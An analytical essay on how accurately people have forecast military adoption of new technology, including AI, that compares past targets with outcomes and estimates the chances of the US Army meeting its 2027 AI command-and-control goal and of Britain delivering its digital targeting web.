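In May 2025 Metaculus asked its forecasters when a G-20 country would field lethal AI weapons that act without any human decision. The median answer was May 2031, with the middle half of the probability between April 2029 and July 2037 and a 7.4% chance of a date after January 2050. Only 17 people had answered. On a broad reading of the question, such weapons were already in the field, because the Phalanx gun fits the description. The forecasters presumably meant something more like a drone that hunts for people, but their median can be compared only with estimates that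 use the same definition.

### Do errors about AI capability carry over to adoption?

Forecasts of AI in general have a longer record than forecasts of military AI. Open Philanthropy (2016) dated the peak of AI hype to 1956–73 and found that many experts became reluctant to predict human-level machines at all after that early optimism proved wrong. Open Philanthropy (2023) reviewed 111 questions about AI on Metaculus, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. It cites an earlier analysis of 64 questions that found only weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

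Both reviews predate the AI models of 2025 and 2026, so neither shows whether forecasters now overestimate or underestimate what AI can do. Military planners also need to know whether either error leads to the same error in forecasts of military adoption.

The military record suggests that forecasters who underestimate AI progress will also underestimate military adoption of some AI products, but not others. Anyone who underestimated chatbots would probably have underestimated GenAI.mil too, because staff only had to open a website to use it. Drones need factories, spare parts, trained operators and a unit willing to take them, so better software alone would not have rescued Replicator. The Pentagon's 2005 drone roadmap underestimated computing power but was too optimistic about unmanned fighters. Better-than-expected AI is therefore a good reason to expect the software to reach its users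 earlier, but a much weaker reason to expect an army to have it in its vehicles earlier.

The good scores on forecasting platforms are almost no evidence of how well a crowd would predict a ten-year military programme. The table has only four scored questions, of which two concern research spending, one a public admission and one company promises. None covers whether a unit received a weapon or used it routinely, and none extends more than about a year ahead.

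### Rewriting a vague question

A more useful record would need better questions. Suppose that in September 2023 a platform had asked, "Will the US military adopt autonomous drones at scale by 2025?" Forecasters would have had to guess what "adopt", "autonomous" and "at scale" meant, and could have argued about the answer for years. A version that someone could settle would read:

> By 31 August 2025, will the Pentagon have delivered at least 2,000 uncrewed aircraft, boats or submarines, bought through the first phase of Replicator, to the military units meant to use them? Systems on order or still with the manufacturer do not count. The answer depends on the first number or range that the Pentagon, the Government Accountability Office or the Congressional Research Service publishes by 31 August 2026, even if the figure is attributed to a former official. If none of them publishes a usable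 figure, the question is void.

A forecasting question on whether the Replicator initiative would keep its promise would have resolved as no. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former defence official who said that only hundreds of systems had reached the forces by the summer of 2025. A forecaster who had given the promise an 80% chance of being kept would have a Brier score of 0.64, and one who had given it 20% would have a score of 0.04.

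Each clause in the question prevents a particular dispute. "First phase" matters because Replicator also had a second phase, which bought defences against drones and whose first purchase was announced in January 2026. The rule about former officials matters because the only public figure came from a former official. The choice of sources matters because a question that depended on the official assessment of whether the systems met commanders' needs in the Pacific would have had no public answer. That assessment, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025), is classified, with no redacted version.

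The threshold also has to suit the evidence that is likely to appear. A report of "hundreds" of drones would clearly mean no if the threshold were 2,000, but could mean yes or no if it were 500. Routine use needs a separate question, such as whether a named unit used the drones in at least two exercises in the year after it received them.

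## Errors the cases share, and their causes

The table lists the main dated or numbered forecasts and targets from the earlier cases, in the order people made them, along with two developments that hardly anyone forecast. "Over" means people promised more than happened, or promised it sooner, and "under" means the reverse. The last column shows whether the adopting country was at war around the forecast's or target's due date or, if it had none, around the time of the outcome.

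| Forecast or target | Made | Due | Outcome | Error | Peace or war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: automated battlefield (Westmoreland) | 1969 | 1979 | One strike in 2003 came close | Over, 3.4 times as long | Peace |
| Target: a few thousand GPS receivers for ground forces | 1970s | None | Over 75,000 for all services by 1995 | Under, by many times | War |
| Target: computerised battle management (DARPA) | 1983 | 1993 | In use about forty years later | Over, 4 times as long | Peace |
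| Forecast: revolution in warfare (Krepinevich) | 1992 | 2002–12 | Guided bombs in the majority for US aircraft from 2001 | About right on speed | War |
| Target: 89,065 JDAM guidance kits | 1990s | None | 199,994 planned by 2006 | Under, 2.2 times | War |
| Target: one third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned | 2000 | 2010 | None in service | Over, total | War |
| Target: one third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | 2000 | 2015 | None in service | Over, total | War |
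| Target: first Future Combat Systems brigade | 2003 | 2010 | Vehicles cancelled in 2009 | Over, total | War |
| Target: China's army completes mechanisation | 2009 | 2020 | Beijing declared success; many old designs remained | Over, by about half | Peace |
| Forecast: fully autonomous weapons possible | 2012 | 2032–42 | Small drones able to pick targets on sale by about 2020 | Under, 12 years or more | Mixed |
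| Target: 133 US cyber teams fully ready | 2013 | September 2018 | May 2018 | About right, slightly early | War |
| Forecast: drone strikes will not proliferate (Gilli and Gilli) | 2016 | None | Armed-drone states rose from 13 to 53, users from at least 8 to 21 | Under, 2.6 to 4 times | Mixed |
| Target: first Maven software in the field | 2017 | End of 2017 | December 2017 | About right | War |
| Target: "AI-ready" Pentagon | 2021 | 2025 | Most parts missed | Over | Peace |
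| Forecast: cyber attacks break Ukraine's defences or will | 2022 | 2022 | No visible effect on the course of the war | Over, total | War |
| Target: thousands of Replicator systems | 2023 | August 2025 | Hundreds | Over, half delivered at most | Peace |
| Target: one million Ukrainian drones | 2023 | 2024 | 2.2 million | Under, 2.2 times | War |
| Target: Ukraine buys 4.5 million FPV drones | 2025 | 2025 | 3 million | Over, two thirds delivered | War |
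| Target: 30,000 Drone Dominance drones | 2025 | July 2026 | 13,440 by late August | Over, 45% delivered | War |
| Hardly any forecast: small explosive drones as an army's main weapon | – | – | Millions a year from 2024 | Missed | War |
| No forecast with a number: chatbots across the Pentagon | – | – | 1.7 million users by July 2026 | Missed | Mixed |

Of the 21 cases, 11 are overestimates, five are underestimates, three are about right and two are developments that forecasters missed. The cases are not a random sample, so these proportions mean little, but they do allow comparisons between kinds of technology.

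### Large platforms and cheap systems

Official targets for major platforms did worst. Congress set goals for unmanned strike aircraft and unmanned ground vehicles, and the Army set a date for its first Future Combat Systems brigade, but none of these was in service by its deadline. China did meet its target, completing its worldwide satellite navigation system in 2020 as promised. It already had a regional version working, whereas Congress wanted a set share of the fleet to be unmanned when no service had agreed to buy the systems. The US Air Force was also four months early in ordering its first production drones to fly alongside fighters, though no combat squadron has them yet.

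All three American targets came due while the United States was at war, but units in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted other equipment. War alone therefore does not speed adoption.

Cheap systems that units wanted for the war they were fighting did much better. American planners eventually wanted more than twice as many JDAM kits as they had first planned, and Ukraine made more than twice as many drones as it had promised. But low prices and wartime demand were not always enough. Ukraine needed huge numbers of artillery shells, which are cheap, yet American output stayed far below its target. No civilian industry makes shells, whereas civilian factories already made GPS receivers and the parts for small drones. Drone Dominance had the same supply problem because its suppliers cannot use Chinese parts. No civilian industry made JDAM kits either, but the kits turned bombs already in stock into guided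 weapons, and Boeing could add a second production line.

Software can outrun forecasts without a war, as chatbots did in the Pentagon's offices.

### Ready weapons, combined weapons and replacements

Forecasts of whether a weapon will exist are right more often than forecasts of whether units will have it, and Kott and Perconti argued for forecasting the two separately. The time between a technology working and units having it varies widely. The US Air Force took more than twenty years to commit to laser-guided bombs that worked in 1968, while the Pentagon gave most of its staff access to finished chatbots on a single day. Readiness can also be hard to forecast. In 1964, RAND's panels expected laser weapons by 1984, about thirty years too early.

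O'Hanlon and the graders of the STAR 21 study both found combinations of technologies especially hard to foresee. But Soviet theorists and Krepinevich foresaw a combination of sensors, computers and guided weapons, and were right about where American air forces were heading. The Army also foresaw a combination when it designed Future Combat Systems, but overestimated how soon the parts would work together. Forecasters seem to miss combinations that users make from parts already on sale, such as a racing drone carrying a grenade, and to overrate those that planners design before the parts exist.

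New systems usually spread faster when they work alongside old ones. O'Hanlon noted in 2018 that drones and other robots had "generally not displaced the other kinds of systems that preceded them". Surveillance drones did not take pilots' jobs, as an unmanned bomber would have. JDAM did displace unguided bombs, but it replaced only the bomb's tail and left the aircraft, the crew and their mission unchanged. Working alongside older systems does not guarantee fast delivery, however. Replicator's drones were meant to add to existing forces, and they still arrived late and in small numbers.

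### Bigger errors about war than about purchases

Forecasts that a technology would win wars quickly have done worse than forecasts that armed forces would buy it. States created cyber forces, but hacking did not make Ukraine give in. American aircraft came to use guided bombs routinely, but the bombs did not defeat the Taliban. Hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, may fit this pattern too. Officials and manufacturers have called them revolutionary, yet Ukraine has intercepted many of Russia's, and the rest have done little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles.

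Small drones are the main exception, because most scholars had expected armed drones to matter little in wars between states. A new weapon's effects can also exceed forecasts, especially when the forecaster is sceptical and the weapon is cheap enough to lose.

### Why programmes promise too much

The physicist Herbert Lin argues in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) that Americans are too optimistic about what new weapons will do in the short term. One of his examples is the railgun, an electromagnetic gun meant to fire shells at hypersonic speed. Navy officials and contractors called it revolutionary and expected ranges of over 200 nautical miles. The Navy cancelled it in 2021, after fifteen years and about $500 million, because barrels wore out quickly, the gun fired slowly and ships could not supply enough power. But the plans for the new class of battleship that President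 Trump announced in December 2025 included a railgun.

Directed-energy weapons, which damage targets with lasers or microwaves, have a similar history. In the 1990s the Air Force began work on a laser carried by a Boeing 747 to destroy ballistic missiles as they climbed. Sheila Widnall, then Air Force secretary, suggested it might rank with the atomic bomb, the jet engine and the microchip. Robert Gates, as defence secretary, objected that the aircraft would have to circle inside enemy airspace, and the Pentagon put it into storage in 2011. In May 2025 Israel published footage of its lasers shooting down Hezbollah drones, which contradicts Lin's further claim that no country has documented a laser kill in battle.

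Lin gives several causes of this optimism. One is the planning fallacy, which means basing an estimate on the best case and ignoring how similar projects went. His example is the estimate that a missile defence of the continental United States could be built within three years for $175 billion, although earlier missile defences ran billions over budget and some delivered nothing. In 1966 the Army secretary told Congress that "all major engineering problems have been solved" in an earlier system. The only site of that system's successor closed within months of opening.

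Motivated reasoning leads people to demand less evidence for welcome conclusions than for unwelcome ones. Early evidence about a programme is also nearly always good, because officials rarely start one without an encouraging result.

The military's "can-do" culture makes doubt look like disloyalty to the mission. General James Abrahamson, who ran the Strategic Defense Initiative, said the United States could do almost anything technically if it decided to. The programme, President Reagan's plan to shield the country from Soviet missiles, spent tens of billions of dollars and deployed no weapons. The survey of Cyber Command staff also suggests that culture is a cause of optimism.

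Strategic misrepresentation is deliberate distortion to win approval or money. Lin concedes that outsiders cannot tell it from sincere optimism, and that the effect on the programme may be the same. In *New Tech, Old Traps* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), he points out that new weapons have an advantage in the competition for funds: nobody owns one yet, so advocates can describe it without the faults that users already know in the old one.

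The fallacy of the last move is the belief that a new weapon will give a lasting advantage because the enemy will be unable to counter it. In the early 1970s the United States put several separately aimed warheads on each of its missiles, and officials expected to keep that lead for a generation. The Soviet Union soon did the same with larger missiles that could carry more warheads. Each side could then destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, which gave both a reason to strike first in a crisis. In Ukraine, Russian forces countered a GPS-guided shell with jamming within weeks.

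Lin's account fits the failed platforms well, but the causes it gives all push forecasts upward, so they cannot explain why planners wanted too few GPS receivers and JDAM kits. They also apply to the whole American military, so they cannot explain why Cyber Command and Project Maven met their dates while Future Combat Systems collapsed. RAND found managers at Future Combat Systems protecting a positive attitude. Maven's team had a narrow task and software it could test with users within months. Optimism probably does the most damage when a programme can run for years before anyone has to show that it works.

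Lin's evidence is mainly confident statements about weapons that later disappointed, and he does not count the confident statements that proved right. He would keep some optimism, since nobody would start a difficult programme without it.

### Amara's law

Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, a California research group, observed that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978 and includes an earlier maxim from the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who wrote in 1965 that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten.

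Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) offers an economic explanation for why forecasters expect too much of a new technology at first and too little later. Early on, they overlook the purchasing rules, compatibility checks, training and established routines that slow adoption. Later, they underestimate what thousands of separate users and companies will build on one another's work. Both errors come from looking at the technology instead of the organisations that will use it. GPS fits the later stage well, because the military eventually put receivers in nearly everything.

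Licklider's version specifies time spans, so it can be checked against the table. Of the five forecasts that looked ahead a year or less, three were overestimates, one was about right and one was an underestimate. His maxim implies that most of the five that looked ahead five to ten years should have been underestimates, but four were overestimates and one was about right. Longer-range forecasts do not give the maxim much support either, since the 1964 RAND panels were mostly decades too early about events twenty or more years away.

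Amara gave no dates, which makes his version almost impossible to refute. If a weapon disappoints, that confirms that people overestimate technology in the short run. If it later succeeds, that confirms that they underestimate it in the long run, and if it hasn't succeeded yet, a defender of the law can say the long run has not arrived. Lin supports the law with GPS, but he also describes how widely people doubted GPS in the 1970s, so they underestimated it in the short run too. In 1977 GAO criticised the programme because its future users had not formally established that they needed it.

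The second half of the law, that people underestimate long-run effects, also looks more accurate than it is because people forget the technologies that failed. Only technologies that became important could have had their long-run effects underestimated, and Lin himself notes that people hear little about innovations that proved not worth the trouble. The law is a sound reminder that users will find unexpected uses for a successful technology, but it doesn't help a forecaster tell which technologies will succeed, or when.

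### Money and reorganisation

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, which holds that the cost and reorganisation an innovation requires slow its spread, explains differences between technologies better than Lin's account does. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) explains that cost depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian companies already make the technology. The organisational burden is heavy if the innovation changes what a force thinks its main job is or threatens its highest-status members, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

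Aircraft carriers required a lot of both. Britain invented them in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and used carrier aircraft mainly to spot targets for the ships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into floating airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to learn carrier warfare and failed.

Applied to the cases here, the theory gives these rough grades, which are not Horowitz's own:

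| Technology | Money | Reorganisation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Maven software | Low | Low | In use within eight months |
| JDAM kits | Low | Low | Demand more than doubled the plan |
| Laser-guided bombs | Low | High, because they devalued pilots' dive-bombing skill | US Air Force committed itself after more than 20 years |
| Cyber forces | Low to create | High to use well | 61 by 2018, but few states active |
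| Unmanned strike aircraft | High | High | None by 2010 |
| FPV drones in Ukraine | Low | High, including a new branch of the armed forces | A main weapon within about two years |

Most of the rows fit this pattern. Horowitz had already contrasted Maven, which threatened nobody's position, with the X-47B carrier drone, which he thought the Navy had dropped partly because of bureaucratic resistance. Maven became much harder to absorb once the Pentagon wanted every command to use it.

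The Ukrainian drones do not fit this pattern, because the army had to reorganise heavily and still adopted them fast. Horowitz expects younger organisations to adapt more easily, but Russia's army is old and very large, and it was the first to bring fibre-optic drones to the front. A simpler explanation is that an army losing soldiers and running out of shells will accept changes it would resist in peacetime. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, from the U.S. Army War College, makes a related argument that in military AI, shortages can speed up innovation while plentiful resources and procurement rules slow it down.

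The theory is also hard to test without circular reasoning. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, critics objected that Horowitz had measured the flexibility of terrorist groups by their age when size would have been a better guide. Horowitz acknowledges a similar risk in explanations based on military culture, because it can be hard to tell whether an organisation is able to adopt something until it has tried. The grades in the table have this weakness because the person who assigned them already knew the outcomes. A fair test would grade, before anyone has fielded a new weapon, how much money and reorganisation it needs.

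### The wish for short wars

Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, blames forecasting errors more on politics than on engineering. His book *The Future of War* (2017) covers about 150 years of British and American predictions. According to Schake in *Book Review Roundtable*, its central argument is that strategists keep expecting one decisive battle, when the ability to endure a long war matters more. They remembered Napoleon's victory at Jena and his defeat at Waterloo but forgot his exhausting campaigns in Spain and Russia.

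In Schake's roundtable, Mike Gallagher, then a US congressman, lists three of Freedman's reasons for failed forecasts: forecasters are often advocates for a policy, bureaucracies discourage thinking about unwelcome possibilities, and people extend the recent past into the future. Freedman also describes the opposite mistake of announcing that everything is about to change. Gallagher complains that Freedman's book devotes too little space to these causes to help officials avoid them.

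Freedman (2025) explains why the errors about war persist. Nobody can make a case for knowingly starting a long war, and a commander who admits that a war might be long seems to doubt his own forces. Planners therefore assume that superior weapons will bring a quick victory, an assumption Freedman calls the short-war fallacy.

This helps explain two opposite errors in the table. A government that expects to win quickly will overstate what its weapons will achieve and buy too few of them. American officials feared running out of JDAM kits in Afghanistan, and Western stocks of shells and missiles proved small once Ukraine needed them. Lin's mechanisms explain the overstatement but not the shortages.

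The 2026 war with Iran is a recent example of a military adopting a technology that worked but did not bring the expected political result. The Maven software helped American forces strike targets very quickly. But in Opinion Global's *Iran and the Forever War Trap*, Freedman judged that the campaign had "already failed as a short war" and had left matters worse than before, because Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz.

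Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh, who were working with the Pentagon's innovation unit, disagreed with Freedman in the same roundtable. They argued that clearly superior technology wins wars between major powers, citing the 1991 victory over Iraq. They blamed the stalemates in Korea and Vietnam on leaders who refused to use everything they had. The Gulf War is good evidence that technology can shorten a battle. But if any war that goes badly counts as one in which leaders held back, no defeat could refute the argument. CNAS (2026) also expects that the United States will not have the lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision weapons.

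Freedman's account applies to errors about wars but does little to explain why programmes run late. The wear on the railgun's barrels, for example, did not depend on how long anyone expected the next war to last.

### The problem with famous cases

A collection of well-known cases can exaggerate how often forecasts go wrong. Suppose that 100 of 200 programmes ran late, and that people remember half of the late ones but only a tenth of the others. They would remember 50 late programmes and 10 punctual ones, so 83% of the programmes they remembered would be late.

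The contrast between platforms and cheap systems could also come from which cases become famous. An expensive aircraft that fails becomes famous because it cost so much, but few people remember a cheap system unless it succeeds. Some cheap systems did fail, such as the three armed SWORDS robots that never fired their weapons in Iraq.

Lists that graders scored in full are less prone to this problem, and they support part of the pattern. Drones took on none of the roadmap's missions against defended enemies, Kott and Perconti's forecasts scored higher for information technologies than for physical ones, and several of the developments missing from STAR 21 were cheap or commercially supplied. But the graders still chose which forecasts and missing developments to include.

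Fourteen of the 21 rows concern American forces, largely because the United States publishes its targets and pays auditors to check them. When a country keeps its targets secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it missed them, so the table is a poor guide to whether American forces are unusually late.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that wartime adoption of cheap systems exceeds forecasts. It rests on GPS receivers, JDAM kits, surveillance drones and Ukraine's drones, all of which people remember because they succeeded. Testing the claim would require a complete list of what an army bought urgently during a war, including equipment that units never unpacked, and nobody has checked forecasts against such a list.

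## Using the record to forecast military uptake of AI

On 30 April 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US Army to enable "AI-driven command and control at Theater, Corps, and Division headquarters by 2027". The order is one line in the US Department of Defense memo *Army Transformation and Acquisition Reform* (2025), which does not define "AI-driven". An order doesn't show that anyone expected the Army to succeed, but a forecaster can still turn it into a question with a checkable answer and estimate the chances from the results of earlier programmes.

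### What the order requires

Command and control is the work of following a battle and directing units in it. The Army plans to modernise it with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a system with four layers: transport (such as satellite links), infrastructure (such as servers), data and applications. Most of the AI would be in the data and application layers, where software combines reports and suggests what to do.

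The deadline, "by 2027", could mean before that year begins or before it ends, because the same memo sets the drone deadline as "by the end of 2026". A deadline of 31 December 2027 gives the Army 32 months. If the deadline is the start of 2027, the Army will miss it within weeks.

The result also depends on which headquarters are counted. The active Army has about 19: 11 divisions, four corps and four theatre commands, which are each responsible for a region. The National Guard has eight more divisions, for a total of 27. The memo asks for drones in "every Division" but doesn't say "every" about headquarters, so a lenient official could claim success with one headquarters at each level. The most natural reading is that the memo means all the active headquarters.

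The wording also leaves open which step of adoption counts:

- **Purchase** has begun. In October 2026 the Army awarded the technology company Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to develop the data layer, according to Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*. The same month it gave nine companies $93.6 million to build applications, as reported in Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*.
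- **Fielding** means that a headquarters has received all four layers.
- **Routine use** means that it runs its exercises and operations on NGC2 and has handed in its old network.

The forecast below is mainly about fielding: how many of the 19 headquarters will have all four layers by 31 December 2027?

Two divisions, the 4th and 25th Infantry, have prototypes. III Armored Corps started receiving equipment in September 2026, but only the transport and infrastructure layers (Lawrence 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). I Corps, which oversees troops in the Pacific, was due to start receiving the full system in October. Its commander, Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, hopes to have it across the corps by the end of fiscal 2027 (30 September 2027), but said the speed depends on resources. The Army asked for $904 million for that year, and in late October Congress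 had not yet passed the annual defence bill.

If I Corps meets that date, four or five headquarters would have the full system: the corps itself, the two test divisions and perhaps one or two other divisions. The Army's published schedule therefore covers about a quarter of the target.

### How long similar purchases took

The table shows when the Army would finish if the order took as long as various earlier efforts, counting from 30 April 2025.

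| Comparison | Time taken | Army's finishing date |
|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, to its first users | A little over 7 months | December 2025 |
| Ukraine's DELTA command software, from official approval to every level of command | About 30 months | October 2027 |
| American rapid purchasing route | 5 years allowed | April 2030 |
| British purchases over £20 million | 6.5 years on average | October 2031 |
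| Maven, to every combatant command | About 107 months | March 2034 |
| Major American weapons, to first capability | 132 months on average | April 2036 |

The last row comes from GAO's 43 completed programmes, so it leaves out cancelled ones. Three of roughly 100 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes reported in the past year that they had ended or were about to. One was the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle that the Army cancelled under the same memo that set the AI target. If 3% of programmes ended each year, about 31% would be gone after twelve years (1 − 0.97¹²). GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) found that since 1990 the costliest programmes have often failed to deliver anything usable.

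Official dates also understate how far programmes slip. Of the 32 programmes GAO examined closely, only two had formally delayed their first capability by more than a year since the previous assessment, compared with six a year earlier. But eight others had postponed earlier tests or production decisions, and six were still working out a new date. The Columbia-class submarine was officially six months late, but its builders were at least 18 months behind the contracted delivery date for the first boat.

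The Pentagon created a rapid purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition", to avoid such delays. Between 2018 and 2025, 40 programmes entered it, 18 of them with immature technology. Of the four that entered to field something quickly, one has fully moved into production. The F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technology, reached full-rate production within five years.

NGC2 is partly like the F-15EX, because its suppliers already sell much of the software. But Lawrence reports that some of the hardware struggled in the heat during a Mojave Desert test that ended in July 2026. The Army still declared the system ready for wider use (Terrill, 2026, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*).

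Militaries adopt new equipment faster in wartime. The Pentagon sent more than 10,000 mine-resistant trucks to Iraq and Afghanistan in about two years. Ukraine's government approved DELTA for its forces in early 2023 and had it at every level of command by the summer of 2025. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, cites a Ukrainian ministry's figure of up to 2,000 successful strikes a day with DELTA's help in 2025. The ministry has an interest in reporting a high number, but the system is clearly in routine use. To meet Hegseth's deadline, a peacetime army would therefore have to move as fast as one fighting for its country's survival.

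In November 2025 the Pentagon proposed an even faster route, which would use commercial products to deliver linked sensors, command software and weapons within 24 months. It said it had no fully funded way to do this.

Military software projects can be slow. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on OCX, a largely software-based ground control system for GPS satellites, before its procurement chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025.

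### A probability from nine earlier targets

Durations are little help in predicting whether a particular deadline will be met. The outcomes of earlier American targets with due dates are a better guide.

| Target and due date | Kind | Share delivered by then |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's battle management software, 1993 | Software or people | 0 |
| One third of strike aircraft unmanned, 2010 | Equipment | 0 |
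| First Future Combat Systems brigade, 2010 | Equipment | 0 |
| One third of ground combat vehicles unmanned, 2015 | Equipment | 0 |
| Maven's first software, 2017 | Software or people | 1 |
| 133 cyber teams, 2018 | Software or people | 1 |
| "AI-ready" Pentagon, 2025 | Software or people | 0.2 (one part of five) |
| Replicator, 2025 | Equipment | 0.3 (middle of the range 0.1 to 0.5) |
| Drone Dominance, first round, July 2026 | Equipment | 0.45 (counted in late August) |

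The Pentagon met two of the nine, or 22%. Laplace's rule, a common correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure so that a short run of failures never produces a forecast of zero. That gives 3 out of 11, or 27%.

The middle value of the nine shares is 0.2. Applied to 19 headquarters, it predicts 3.8, almost the same as the four or five that the I Corps schedule implies. The agreement is partly luck, because the answer changes a great deal with the reference class:

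| Reference class | Targets met | Chance with Laplace's rule | Middle share delivered | Headquarters out of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 2 of 9 | 27% | 0.2 | 4 |
| Software or people | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0.6 | 11 |
| Equipment | 0 of 5 | 14% | 0 | 0 |

NGC2 belongs partly to both classes because it is software that runs on new radios, antennas and servers. The equipment class's figure is already too low, since two divisions have prototypes. The software class's figure is probably too high. Maven's first users were a small group of analysts, and adding OCX to the class as a failure would lower that figure from 50% to 43%.

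These percentages leave out the Army's progress so far. Thirteen months before the deadline, the published plan covers about a quarter of the headquarters, one corps has half the layers, and the funding is uncertain. A forecaster who thinks this evidence is ten times as likely in a programme that will miss its target as in one that will meet it should divide the odds of success by ten. A 27% chance, or odds of 3 to 8, then becomes odds of 0.3 to 8, or about 4%. The same adjustment gives 9% starting from the software class and 2% starting from the equipment class.

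The factor of ten is a judgement. A factor of five would give 7% for all nine cases, and a factor of twenty would give 2%. With any of these factors, the 19 headquarters will probably not all have the system.

The chance of reaching at least half the headquarters also starts at 27%, because the Pentagon delivered half or more of only two targets, the same two it met. The bad signs are weaker evidence here, since the Army could still speed up after I Corps. Dividing the odds by three gives odds of 0.125, or a probability of about 11%.

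War could raise these figures, but only if headquarters wanted NGC2 for it. The war with Iran in 2026 brought Maven many new users, and a headquarters with working AI software has less need of a replacement. NGC2's first corps is preparing for a war in the Pacific, which has not begun. If a Pacific war raised the chance of equipping half the headquarters from 10% to 25%, and had a 10% chance of starting in time, the overall forecast would rise by only 1.5 percentage points, which is too little to change the peacetime estimate.

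The remaining estimates depend on the I Corps schedule. Deliveries were due to start in October 2026, and the corps hopes to finish twelve months later, with three months to spare. That allows a slip ratio of up to 15 ÷ 12, or 1.25, whereas Replicator's slip ratio was 1.5 on a generous count.

| Claim about 31 December 2027 | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least three of the 19 headquarters have all four layers | 75% |
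| At least five do | 40% |
| At least ten do | 10% |
| All 19 do | 4% |
| At least three use NGC2 routinely and have handed in their old network | 35% |
| All 19 use some AI software, such as Maven, in their daily work | 85% |
| The Army or the Pentagon says it has met the target | 60% |

The most likely number of headquarters is about four, with an 80% chance that it falls between two and nine. Including the National Guard would not change that number, but four headquarters would then be 15% of the total instead of 21%. The last two rows matter because the broad meaning of "AI-driven" is much easier to satisfy, and officials could declare success based on Maven alone.

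If I Corps finishes on time, 14 headquarters will still need the system. If the Army then equips about 4.5 a year, roughly one corps and its divisions, all 19 headquarters would have it just over three years later, in late 2030. That is about 67 months after the order instead of 32, a slip ratio of 2.1.

### Britain's targeting web

The UK's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 set a similar target, a "digital targeting web" in 2027 that would link sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. This target is harder to grade because, according to RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain’s Digital Targeting Web*, the programme has no overall measurable objectives, and officials have also described their aim to industry as faster and more precise targeting by 2030. Luke Pollard, the minister responsible, says the web is "not a single, discrete system" (UK Defence Journal's *UK Digital Targeting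 Web minimum product due this year*). When an MP asked whether the plans were on schedule, Pollard replied in January 2026 that the ministry was making progress and would monitor delivery to keep it on track (Parallel Parliament's *Military Intelligence* (2026)).

The review allowed at most 31 months to deliver the web. Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) puts the average for British purchases over £20 million at 6.5 years, or 78 months. At that pace, the web would arrive in late 2031, a slip ratio of 2.5. The funding suggests a similar date. Janes, a defence publisher, reports £420 million for the underlying networks and £740 million for connecting sensors, commanders and weapons up to 2029/30, then at least £17 billion for the networks and the web between 2030 and 2035. About 94% of this money would come after the deadline.

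British forces have already tested a first version of the digital targeting web in Norway, and the ministry wants a minimum viable product in 2026. A reasonable forecast is therefore an 80% chance that ministers announce delivery of the web by the end of 2027, but only a 10% chance that all three services use it routinely by then. The estimates differ because of how the target is worded. RUSI's *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action* points out that most of the review's dated commitments are about setting up institutions and processes. A ministry can meet those commitments without any unit receiving equipment.

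### Whether AI will break the pattern

All nine American targets may be a poor guide to military uptake of AI if AI spreads differently from earlier military technology, and there are good reasons to think it does. Commercial companies pay for most of its development, so an army can adapt a product rather than invent one. Once software works in one headquarters, extending it to another takes accounts and training but no new factory. Suppliers can also improve the software for every user at once within months, whereas an air force may wait a decade for a better aircraft.

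The strongest evidence for this view is how fast Maven and the Pentagon's chatbot site gained users. A forecaster who expects NGC2 to spread like them should start from the base rate for software, which raises the estimated chance of full success from 4% to 9%.

The main historical argument for slower uptake compares AI with electricity. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) classify both as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have many uses and depend on other inventions and on reorganisation. They argue that such technologies change armed forces late and through many small improvements. The British navy began firing guns electrically in the early 1870s, yet by 1914 only about half the ships in its battle fleet could fire all their guns from one central position. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because captains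 saw orders from shore as a threat to their authority.

Electricity's military effects were also hard to foresee. Popular writers expected electric death rays. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who led the campaign for electrical equipment, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects may not come until around the 2050s.

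That date depends heavily on the starting year. Counting from DARPA's 1983 programme, a forty-year wait would have ended in 2023. AI also seems to be spreading faster than radio did. Radio took 26 years to get from Heinrich Hertz's demonstration of radio waves in 1888 to the Royal Navy's patchy worldwide network in 1914. AI took 14 years to get from the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012 to the use of Maven by every American combatant command. Ding and Dafoe note evidence that adoption is speeding up, and that a single case can't prove a general rule.

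But their claim is about when a technology transforms fighting, which happens after the technology is in routine use. Every division could have AI software by 2030 and still plan its battles much as it does now. The electricity comparison is therefore weak evidence against the Army's fielding target and stronger evidence against a quick change in how armies fight.

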